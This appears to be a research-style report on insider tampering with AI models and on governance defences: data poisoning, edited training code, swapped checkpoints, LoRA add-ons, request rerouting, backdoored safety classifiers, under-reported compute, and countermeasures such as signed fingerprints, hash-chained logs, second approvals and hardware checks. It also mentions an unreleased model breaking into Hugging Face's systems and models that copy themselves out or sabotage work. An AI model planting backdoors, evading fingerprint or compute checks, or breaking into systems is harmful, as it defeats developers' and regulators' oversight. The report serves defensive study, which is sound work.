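Data poisoning leaves evidence in the training data, if the developer keeps that data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, regular checks that files are unchanged, and a record of every filter or edit the developer applies. An investigator who finds a strange behaviour can then search for the examples that caused it. If the developer lacks these records, an administrator can restore the original files after training and leave no evidence of the poisoning except in the model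 itself.

### Training code

Training code selects the examples a model sees, scores each answer and sets how much the weights change in response. Someone who controls this code can affect the model as much as someone who controls the data, and can alter examples in memory after the stored files have passed every check.

Engineers normally change training code through a shared repository, which records the author of each edit and lets colleagues review it. An administrator with root access to a training machine can bypass the repository by editing only the running copy of the code. The repository still holds the correct version, and evidence of the edit disappears when the job ends unless another system has recorded what ran.

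The effect on the model can be hard to interpret because training runs fail or produce poor results for many innocent reasons. This is partly why ByteDance and its former intern could dispute what had happened to a project there. Banerjee and Aarne left sabotage of training infrastructure outside their study but called it "quite plausible". They did consider an insider replacing a working data filter with a less accurate one. A developer can test for this by regularly feeding the filter known bad examples and checking that it still removes them.

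Rerunning a training job is not a reliable way to check a suspicious model, because two runs of the same code usually give slightly different weights even without tampering. The weights also change at every step, so there is no fixed file to compare against during training. Banerjee and Aarne suggest recording the data batch, settings and weights at each step, but say this would probably need too much storage. They also call for research into training runs that anybody could repeat exactly. Until developers have something like that, a malicious change to running code may be the least traceable way to alter a model, though there is little public evidence about how often such a change would succeed.

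### Stored checkpoints

Replacing a finished checkpoint takes less knowledge of training and requires only write access to the storage or the model registry. Banerjee and Aarne are right that crude damage to the weights is easy to detect. Weights set to zero are obvious in the file, and adding random noise raises the loss, the model's error on test text.

A competently trained replacement might barely stand out, judging by the measurements of Lamerton and Roger. They compared each altered model with the original on ordinary chats using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one model's predictions have moved from another's:

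KL = Σ P_original · log(P_original / P_altered)

The sum covers every possible next token, and the researchers averaged it over many positions in the text. In their main models, the average stayed below 0.006 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). On text written by the original model, 0.006 nats corresponds to a rise in perplexity of about 0.6%, since e^0.006 ≈ 1.006. In three other models, trained on the poisoned data with a much larger amount of ordinary chat data, the average was 0.020 to 0.024 nats, or a rise of a little over 2%.

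The gap was small because the researchers penalised drift on ordinary chats during training, and an attacker could do the same. A developer who tested only loss and benchmark scores would have little reason to suspect the new file, especially if colleagues had been fine-tuning the model for legitimate reasons. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, but there is no obvious reason a larger one would be harder to fine-tune discreetly.

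Inspecting the weights for a hidden backdoor is also unreliable. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme on this problem that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2019. Statistical analysis of the weights worked best on small models and much less well on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was more effective but took far more computing. The programme's final assessment was that traditional detection methods are unworkable for large language models. Even after finding a backdoor, the researchers could not be certain of removing all of it.

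A developer who still has a trustworthy record of the original model can compare fingerprints instead of using these methods. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which changes if even a single weight changes. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed fingerprints the most promising defence against swapped models.

Suppose a developer saves checkpoints on days 10, 20 and 30 of training and plans to release the last. The release team lists the three checkpoints' fingerprints, marks the third as approved, and signs the list with a cryptographic key that it keeps off the cluster. The serving machines hold the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

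If an administrator overwrites the approved checkpoint with a fine-tuned copy, the next server to load the file calculates its fingerprint, finds that it isn't on the signed list of approved fingerprints, and does not run it. If the administrator edits the list as well, the list's signature will no longer be valid. The check doesn't measure behaviour, so it would reject even a copy that did well in tests.

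Suppose the same administrator had instead added 250 poisoned documents to the training data on day 5. By day 30, the backdoor would be part of the checkpoint. The release team would fingerprint that file and sign the list correctly, and every server would accept the model. Swapping the checkpoint on day 30, just before the team calculates the fingerprint, would succeed in the same way, as would any swap by someone who can use the signing key.

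Even to stop simple swaps, the team has to manage the list carefully. If servers accepted any checkpoint on it, an administrator could load the one from day 20, which might predate the safety training. Engineers often compress weights before serving them, which changes the fingerprint, so the team also has to sign the compressed file. Banerjee and Aarne would require several people to authorise a release and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint.

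### The serving layer

An administrator can also change what users receive without changing the approved weights. The simplest way is to edit the system prompt, as happened in the unauthorised changes to Grok. This requires permission to edit a configuration file or database entry. Anyone who looks at the prompt can read the new text, and if the developer keeps old versions, comparing them immediately reveals the change. Banerjee and Aarne note that a prompt could also contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model, so one small edit could activate a change somebody made months earlier.

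Add-on weights are less visible. Developers often adapt a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. Lamerton and Roger created their secret loyalties this way, using a rank of 16. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at that rank together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

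A server can load an add-on to the model from a small separate file. The fingerprint of the main checkpoint then still matches the signed list, although the model behaves differently. To catch this, the developer has to fingerprint every file that affects the output and have the server refuse to load any others. Someone with root on the server could also merge the add-on into the weights in memory after the check, leaving the files on disk unchanged.

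The third possibility is to send requests to a different model. Large services use routing software to spread requests over many servers and model versions, so an administrator who controls its settings could direct all users, or only certain customers, to an altered copy. The approved model would pass any inspection because it hasn't changed, and if only certain customers were diverted, a tester outside that group would see only normal answers. However, the routing settings and network logs should record the diversion, and somebody may notice the chips being used to run the altered copy.

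Many services also use a smaller model, called a classifier, to block dangerous requests, and an attacker may find it easier to alter than the main model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier of this kind. The classifier's general performance fell so little that ordinary adversarial testing could miss the change.

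Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking periodically that the model in service matches its reference fingerprint, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. To cover the serving layer, the check would have to include the prompt, any add-ons, the safety classifier and the route a request takes. If the check runs as an ordinary program on the same server, an administrator with root can change the result.

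## Can governance software be trusted on machines an administrator controls?

Governance software enforces rules about AI or records whether they were followed, and four kinds matter most. Usage logs record who sent which requests to a model, and misuse classifiers block the dangerous ones. Safety-test records show that a developer tested a model, and release approvals show that somebody agreed to deploy it. Compute counts add up the arithmetic in a training run so that the developer can report the total to a regulator. The fourth kind, checks inside AI chips, is still mostly a proposal. These checks would establish where a chip is or restrict what its owner can run on it.

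### The reference monitor

Computer scientists have had a standard for enforcement software since 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat was a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to write programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to read, change or run something with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

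- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always consults it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An attacker can rewrite the rules if the enforcement mechanism isn't tamper-proof, or go around them if it can be bypassed. If the mechanism is too large to verify, nobody can know whether it prevents either.

Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that limit while it did jobs for the user, such as reading from a disk. The system therefore didn't run every access through the monitor. The operating system also had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

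This design still depended on trusting some people. Anderson assumed that guards and locks would protect the machine, and he wanted only fully cleared staff to write the security code because a dishonest programmer could leave a backdoor. An administrator of an AI cluster is in a similar position to those staff. Governance software can meet all three conditions against ordinary users and still fail against someone who controls the layer beneath it.

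### Which condition fails

Usage logs and misuse classifiers are weakest on the second condition. They cover only the requests that pass through them, so an administrator who can run another copy of the model can bypass both. Logs also fail the first condition if they are stored on a machine the administrator controls, which is one reason Banerjee and Aarne list tamper-proof logging among the basic protections for AI infrastructure. Classifiers fail the third condition even at an honest company, because most are neural networks, which nobody can test on every possible input.

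Release approvals and test records can't be trusted when an administrator can edit the database that holds them. A digital signature protects the approval, but the test results behind it usually come from programs on the developer's own machines. Someone who alters a result before the reviewers see it can get them to sign a false record.

Approvals can fail the second condition too, because a company may use a model internally long before the official release process begins. California's SB 53 nominally covers this gap. According to Delaney and colleagues, it requires developers to review whether their safeguards are adequate before deploying a frontier model or using it extensively inside the company, and New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical text. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards, and a regulator reading the resulting reports still relies on the company's records.

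Compute counts fail the first two conditions. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for arithmetic operations and memory traffic, but engineers can access them through the chip's firmware, and Nvidia designed them to help find faults. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) therefore considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile operator. Even an accurate counter covers only its own chip, and somebody at the company decides which chips to include in the total.

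Chip-based checks are meant to meet the first two conditions by putting the monitor in a layer below the administrator's control. Whether they would work depends on designs that mostly don't exist yet.

### How a tenth of the machines can change a legal duty

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Ansari gives this threshold as current in April 2026. The Act allows the threshold to be changed, and some researchers have recommended raising it to 10^26.

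Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak and averages 40% of that. The total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

which is just over the threshold. If the report leaves out a tenth of the machines, the total falls to 9.3 × 10^24 and the presumption no longer applies. Leaving out about 360 chips would be enough. The developer would also arrive at 9.3 × 10^24 by reporting 36% use instead of 40%, or 27 days instead of 30.

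If the submitted logs omit some machines but are otherwise unaltered, every remaining entry can be genuine, so closer inspection of those logs would find nothing wrong. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify the computing that developers report. A small omission matters only when a training run is near a threshold, but developers have an obvious reason to keep runs just below one.

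More software on the same cluster wouldn't solve the problem, because the same people would control it. The regulator needs a figure from another source. Sales records or a count of the chips in the building would show 10,000 chips instead of 9,000. But an inventory doesn't measure how hard the chips worked. At peak speed for the whole month, they could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so the regulator would know only that the true total was below that.

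An electricity meter outside the servers gives some of the missing information. If the report described a thousand chips as idle, a meter on their supply could show that they were drawing as much power as the others. It is much harder to work out how many operations a given amount of energy paid for. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the energy used over a period as

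E = r_declared · C_declared + r_hidden · C_hidden + E_0

where each C is a number of operations, each r is the average energy per operation, and E_0 covers idle power, cooling and other overheads. The meter gives only E, while the operator influences every term on the right. In tests on an Nvidia A100, changing the number format altered the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and changing the values being multiplied altered it by up to 1.88.

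Kimpson and colleagues used these measurements to calculate the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in its declared number format, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. This is a cautious upper limit, but they also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41% of capacity. If the whole cluster in the example behaved like that one chip, 41% of its capacity would be about 1.06 × 10^25 operations, enough for a second training run above the EU threshold.

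The limit fell to 0.059 when the researchers gave the verifier every extra capability they considered, including the right to rerun the declared work. Power readings are therefore useful for testing a detailed declaration, but they can't replace one.

### When the operator is the adversary

Most of this research concerns international agreements, in which a government may be helping the operator cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for methods that would work even against states determined to conceal violations. They say a verifier must confirm both that the work an operator declares is real and follows the rules, and that the operator has no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

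When the operator controls the machine, the operator's own counters and logs still need checking. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator controls the workload, the chip's speed and its idle states. They also assume that the verifier has a meter it can trust and that the declared work really ran, though this last assumption would need a separate check. They point out that counters on the operator's chips would need protected reading paths and monitoring firmware that do not yet exist.

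Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a more detailed electrical measurement. He attached a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and sampled it about 200,000 times a second. He assumed that the operator controlled all the software but could not touch the probe. The verifier first recorded the current during work it had agreed to allow, and a statistical model then flagged readings that looked different, so the method needs no examples of cheating.

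The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes in one test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. This result is much better than that of the power calculation, but the task was easier because the probe only had to recognise the pattern of training, not measure its amount, and the operator in the test did not adapt to the detector. The experiment used a small model of 168 million parameters on a single chip.

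A weakness of the method is that the verifier records its reference on the operator's machine. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it. The verifier therefore needs independent evidence of what was running during the recording.

Another approach is to monitor all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that fingerprints this traffic while the operator keeps the underlying data. An auditor can later pick some fingerprints and require the operator to produce the matching data and show that its declared work accounts for that data.

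A random sample can be small even if the traffic is enormous. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This assumes that an auditor can recognise a false record, but rerunning AI work exactly enough to do so is still difficult. The device also depends on physical monitoring of the site, because a cable or radio link that bypasses it would make the fingerprints incomplete. It is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of secret training out unnoticed, and would not directly stop the training itself.

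An AI company guarding against one dishonest administrator has an easier task than a treaty inspector, because its security staff can keep the power readings, purchase records and network data on systems where that administrator has no account. If the company's leaders want the count to be wrong, only evidence held by an outsider will help.

### Checks inside the chip

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated how close each was to deployment. The table covers those most relevant to location and permitted use.

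| Proposal | What it would do | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Estimate a chip's distance from known servers | Near-term in software; stronger hardware versions need research | An operator might build equipment to fake the location |
| Chip registry | Track each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term | Does not show what a chip computes |
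| Compute meter on the chip | Count operations, and possibly stop at a limit | Needs research | No working prototype for this purpose |
| Renewable licence | Slow or stop a chip unless an authority renews its permission | Needs research | Gives the authority power over other countries' computers |
| Limits on links between chips | Prevent owners from joining chips into very large clusters | Speculative on the chip itself | New training methods need less communication |

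Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The check no longer shows where the chip is if someone copies its secret key to another machine.

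Designers have proposed two main structures for meters and licences. One would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which would stop part of the chip unless the circuit received regular authorisation. The other, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would put the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would monitor the data and instructions passing in and out, which corresponds closely to Anderson's requirement that the system always consult the monitor. According to Ansari, this version is easier to protect physically, but one flaw could defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

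A chip can protect its own count from an administrator, but the counts must still be added up across chips, and a chip can't establish that the operator has declared all the others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that an operator could split a job to stay under a limit, and suggests central licence servers or limits on cluster size in response.

### Cost, secrecy and feasibility

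Some of these measures would be fairly cheap. According to one estimate cited by Ansari, a location-checking network would cost less than $1 million over several years. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their traffic device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, though equipping large data centres would cost more. Ten thousand security circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that each circuit would need more than 40,000 once designers add protection against physical attacks.

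Delay is a more serious problem. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. Meanwhile, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, older chips would keep running with few or no guarantees. Proposed external devices would avoid part of that delay because operators could fit some of them to existing servers.

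Companies and governments also have good reasons not to show a verifier their models, data and code. Cankaya and colleagues would send the verifier only fingerprints of the data. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of the outgoing signal so it could confirm that nothing else was leaving. If the verifier challenged a record, the data would go to a secure facility that checked it without showing it to the verifier. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other, but the operator would have to store large amounts of traffic for years if an agreement demanded it.

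Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would leave most researchers and businesses alone. Ansari still considers perfect privacy and perfect verification incompatible. Another objection is that whoever issues remote licences could switch off another country's computers. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger of abuse, but nobody has worked out in detail how that would work.

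The broadest objection to rules based on computing power is that it is too easy to distribute. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents over ordinary internet connections, and developers can transfer abilities from a large model to one whose own training stays below a threshold. Ansari accepts that such methods weaken these rules and says regulators will eventually need to test what models can do as well. It remains unclear whether widely distributed training can keep up with the largest clusters.

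Ansari does not expect any chip to withstand a determined state with a specialist laboratory, and suggests the standard nuclear inspectors use, that tampering should leave evidence. This is reasonable for a treaty with inspections, because opening and altering thousands of chips individually would be slow and hard to hide. It offers less protection if nobody examines the hardware.

Baker and colleagues respond to the technical uncertainty by combining six largely independent kinds of evidence. These come from security features inside chips, external network taps, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that determined operators can get around the first three, which are technical, until researchers make substantial progress. The last three are based on people and need little new technology,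 but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to whoever is responsible. In the reporting example, the engineers who maintain the thousand missing chips would probably know that the machines had been running.

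## How far do access rules, second approvals and outside logs help?

AI companies need people with root access, but they can limit what any one of those people can do alone and keep logs that they cannot edit. RAND published a detailed set of such measures in 2024, after interviewing more than 30 specialists, who generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. It sorted the measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before.

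### Limits on what one person can do

An administrator with permanent root access can log in to a server at any time and for any reason. Under a system of temporary access, they normally have none. To repair a server, they file a request naming the machine, the reason and the time needed. A separate access system checks the request and issues a credential that expires after, say, an hour. At SL3, RAND wants nobody to have persistent access to the weights or to the code that protects them.

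Access that expires would probably have stopped Wang, who deleted his company's files through an account he should already have lost access to. It also makes a stolen credential less useful. It does much less against an administrator who has a genuine repair to do, because altering a file may take only minutes. Whoever runs the access system can also grant root to anyone.

A second approval requires a colleague to read and agree to a request before the system issues the credential or a change takes effect. SL3 requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and security staff to review any sensitive action beforehand. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before approval. This gives other staff time to notice a malicious change, and prevents an intruder who controls two employees' computers from proposing and approving one overnight. RAND warns that the rule is useless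 if the software has an option to force a change through, or if someone can edit the files directly, as an administrator with root on the machine that stores the code may be able to do.

Companies can reduce this danger by running only code that they have reviewed and signed. After reviewers approve a change, a build system turns the source code into a program and signs it with a key that no single administrator can use. Servers then refuse any program without a valid signature. SL3 also includes frequent comparisons with a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights.

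Someone with root on a server may still be able to disable the program that checks signatures, unless something below the operating system protects it. A valid signature also shows only that the company approved the code, and reviewers miss things. AI software is especially hard to review because it relies on so much code written elsewhere. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review for this reason.

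None of these rules works if the same people run the servers, set the rules and check whether anyone broke them. A company can divide the work so that administrators cannot approve their own requests or edit the audit records, and auditors can read the records but have no root access. The auditors need enough staff and authority to act on what they find. At SL3, the security team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At SL4, it has about 100 people and can overrule product managers and company leaders.

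Operators can also limit how much data people take out. In one arrangement RAND describes, researchers can run any code on the weights, but each may export only one gigabyte a month, and no more than 50 accounts have this right. A single thief would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to export a one-terabyte model, while 50 people working together would need 20 months.

RAND recommends assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the file, because a thief could compress the weights or take only some of them. On that assumption, one person would need more than eight years to steal it, and the group of fifty would need two months. So the limit is strong against one insider but fairly weak against a large conspiracy.

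### Logs outside the administrator's control

To keep a log out of its administrators' reach, a server can send each entry immediately to a machine where they have no account. A separate team or another company might run that machine. If the server sent entries only once an hour, an administrator would have up to an hour to change them.

SL2 includes a log that accepts new entries but no edits. At SL4, hardware enforces this restriction. Log entries pass through a data diode, a link that carries data in one direction only, into a separate network with no other connection.

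The recipient can detect later changes more easily if the log is a hash chain. The server calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint. With three entries and a hash function H, the fingerprints are

F₁ = H(entry 1)
F₂ = H(F₁, entry 2)
F₃ = H(F₂, entry 3)

In the table, an administrator later changes the second entry to "restarts a job". The fingerprints are invented, and real ones are much longer.

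| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00: administrator receives root for one hour | 7c1a | 7c1a |
| 2 | 09:20: administrator copies a checkpoint | e09b | 5f38 |
| 3 | 10:00: administrator's access ends | 44d2 | b716 |

If the administrator changes only the text, it no longer matches its fingerprint. Anyone can run a hash function, so the administrator could also recalculate the second and third fingerprints to make the log look consistent again. But the altered log would then end in b716, and the outside party received 44d2 at ten o'clock. That one fingerprint is enough to reveal a change to any earlier entry. To find out what the entry originally said, the outside party also needs its own copy of the text.

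Suppose the server never recorded the copying because the logging program had stopped or did not cover that kind of access. The log would contain only the first and last events, with correct fingerprints, and the outside copy would match it. A hash chain protects existing entries, but it cannot show that the log is complete or that an entry was true when the server wrote it.

The storage system or the network equipment might have a record of a large transfer that is missing from the server's log, provided that people other than the server's administrator control it. The server can also send a regular signal that logging is still active, so that the recipient notices if the signal stops, but this does not help with events that a working logger does not record.

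Somebody also has to read the logs, and Google read them too late in Linwei Ding's case. At SL3, staff examine samples of sensitive activity and software checks for anomalies. At SL4, any activity outside a small set of well-understood behaviours raises an alert.

### How likely are two disloyal administrators?

The case for second approvals rests on a simple calculation. If each of n administrators is disloyal with probability p, independently of the others, then

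P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)^n − n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1)

If each of 50 administrators has a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 39%, and the chance that at least two are is about 9%. The 1% is illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable figure for AI companies. The table applies it to RAND's SL3 limits on how many people can have each kind of access to the weights.

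| Kind of access | Maximum number of people | At least one disloyal | At least two disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any code, with limited output | 100 | 63% | 26% |
| Direct access on an isolated network | 50 | 39% | 9% |
| Permission to copy the weights | 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

Cutting the group from 50 to 20 roughly halves the chance that it includes one disloyal member, but reduces the chance that it includes two by about four-fifths. Small groups and second approvals therefore work well together. The 9% chance of two disloyal members in a group of 50 overstates the danger if the two do not know about each other. When the access system picks the approver at random, a disloyal administrator has only a 1% chance of getting a disloyal approver.

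These figures depend on administrators becoming disloyal independently, which is doubtful if they might be working for the same outside employer. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a foreign intelligence service targets the company, and that each administrator then has a 20% chance of giving in. Each administrator's overall risk is still 1% (0.05 × 0.20), but if one works for the service, the chance that a given colleague does too is 20%. The chance of at least two disloyal administrators falls to about 5%, because in most cases no service targets the company. But when one does, it recruits ten administrators on average, and they can approve one another's requests.

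RAND gives several reasons to think that one organisation could recruit more than one person. Recruiters need not reveal whom they work for, and can adapt their story to each employee. They might tell someone who thinks the company is too secretive that the goal is transparency, and someone worried about the pace of AI that the goal is to slow it down. Recruiters can also threaten an employee's family. Some states train people before they apply for jobs, and because companies look for similar qualities, the same agents can apply to several of them.

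Emergencies also weaken the rule. A service may fail when the second approver is asleep, or the approval system may be broken, so companies commonly keep an emergency route that lets one person act alone. An immediate alert and a review the next day would discourage abuse, but they might come too late to prevent damage. SL5 puts security so far ahead of keeping the service running that it forbids staff to connect outside equipment to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. That rule would be hard to follow for a company whose customers expect its models to be available all day.

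Orders from executives can defeat a second approval even if both administrators are honest. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes access granted by an organisation's own leaders. At SL4, RAND recommends vetting investors and telling employees how to go outside the company, for example to the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access that involves a senior official. Such reporting depends on employees recognising an illegitimate order.

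### Five security levels

The levels treat insiders very differently.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Main measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Minimum necessary permissions; a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Logs that accept no edits; insiders are outside the threat model |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees | No persistent access; two approvals; limits on numbers; background checks |
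| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A 24-hour review period; hardware-protected logs; closer monitoring of people with direct access |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters; weights on an isolated network or inside specialised hardware |

A company can reach SL2 and be well defended against ordinary hackers while placing almost no restrictions on its administrators. RAND says insiders are one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, every six months the company screens everyone with access to the weights. It also gives outside testers employee credentials to see what an insider could do.

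SL3 also includes training staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information. This makes reporting worthwhile, but apparently no one noticed such behaviour in the other 60% or so.

At SL4, everyone with access to internal resources comes under an insider programme like the one the US government requires for classified data. People with direct access to the weights come under a stricter programme, modelled on the US Personnel Reliability Program, with some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

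The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher security levels. Some said a company could not secure its weights unless the number of people with access was in the low tens, while others thought so strict a limit was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggested that better interfaces would ease the conflict by letting researchers do more of their work without direct access to the weights.

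The levels cover only the theft of weights, although second approvals and signed code also make tampering harder. Banerjee and Aarne propose extending the work to tampering through voluntary security frameworks from the US standards agency NIST that cover the whole development of a model. They also want teams from US intelligence agencies to test how well AI companies protect their infrastructure. Testing matters as much as the written standard, because a forgotten administrator account can bypass even a well-written approval rule.

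### What developers say about insiders

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which insiders it does not claim to stop. Before May 2025, its ASL-3 security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the revision minor. The change was considerable for administrators, because a sophisticated insider no longer needed a link to a foreign state to be excluded.

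The exclusion of sophisticated insiders was still in place in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July relies on regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", and provides for external review. Outside reviewers could test the company's account of its insider defences, which is useful even if the defences do not change.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework is broader but less specific. Delaney and colleagues quote it as requiring safeguards that are robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". This wording does not exclude sophisticated insiders, but it does not specify how capable an insider the safeguards should stop, so an outsider would find it hard to judge whether OpenAI had met the requirement.

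OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capabilities before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also work during development, when employees can reach a model that the public cannot. An internal group of OpenAI leaders oversees the framework and recommends safeguards, which offers limited protection if the problem is an order from the leadership. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities.

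In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and another, Astra, showed signs of reaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment during training. Stronger monitoring might also catch a person who misuses the training system, if it covers administrators' actions as well as the models'.

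Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025) gives examples of safeguards for important internal uses of its models. Delaney and colleagues quote its concern about a "significant risk of the model undermining human control". The passage is about model behaviour, so readers can learn little from it about how far the company restricts its own administrators.

The three statements are therefore hard to compare. Anthropic promises the least protection against skilled insiders, but it states its position most clearly. Another company's vaguer policy is not evidence of better protection.

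### Reporting insider defences to regulators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most direct requirement. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, including models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage. They must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office, which supervises the rules, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. The code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still show that they comply with the AI Act.

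California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, address the subject more generally by requiring developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using frontier models inside the company. Developers may redact parts of the plan. They must also report on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but according to Delaney and colleagues, the laws leave them considerable freedom over what to include. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

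In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a more detailed report that would satisfy both the European and American rules. Developers would describe their insider defences in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use a description of the company's monitoring and vetting to avoid them. Companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests for the same reason. The material on misbehaving models would be separate, and developers could publish much of it in summary.

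The annex would cover:

- the number of employees and contractors at each level of access, including access to the weights of retired models
- who can use versions of a model with fewer safety filters
- background checks, breaches of security rules and the number of people flagged as possible risks
- logging, limits on data transfers and actions that need several approvals
- security tests in which an insider has help from a foreign intelligence service

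Companies would have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any gaps. If a change seriously undermined the case that internal use was safe, they would have 14 days to submit a full update. Otherwise they would report every quarter.

A regulator with these figures could compare companies on measures the public cannot see, such as how many people can reach the weights, and check whether a promised limit on access was real. But the company would still supply the numbers. Delaney and colleagues accept that reports cannot replace technical safeguards and are useful only if regulators can assess them. To assess reports about second approvals and logs, an inspector would have to try the emergency route, look for accounts that bypass the rules, and compare the company's records with a copy held elsewhere.

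## How is hardware isolation meant to keep administrators out?

Access rules limit when an administrator gets root on a host. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the processor, is meant to limit what an administrator with root can read and alter on that host, even if they also control the hypervisor and start-up firmware. Administrators can still start, stop and repair the host.

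Companies have long encrypted files on disk and data crossing a network, but an ordinary server holds a running model's weights unencrypted in memory. Confidential computing is the industry's term for protecting data during processing. It requires the customer to trust the companies that design the chips instead of the people who run the server.

### Confidential virtual machines

In cloud data centres, the usual form of TEE is the confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts to protect it from the host. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The hypervisor still creates the virtual machine and gives it memory and processor time, but the processor is designed to stop the hypervisor from reading its contents.

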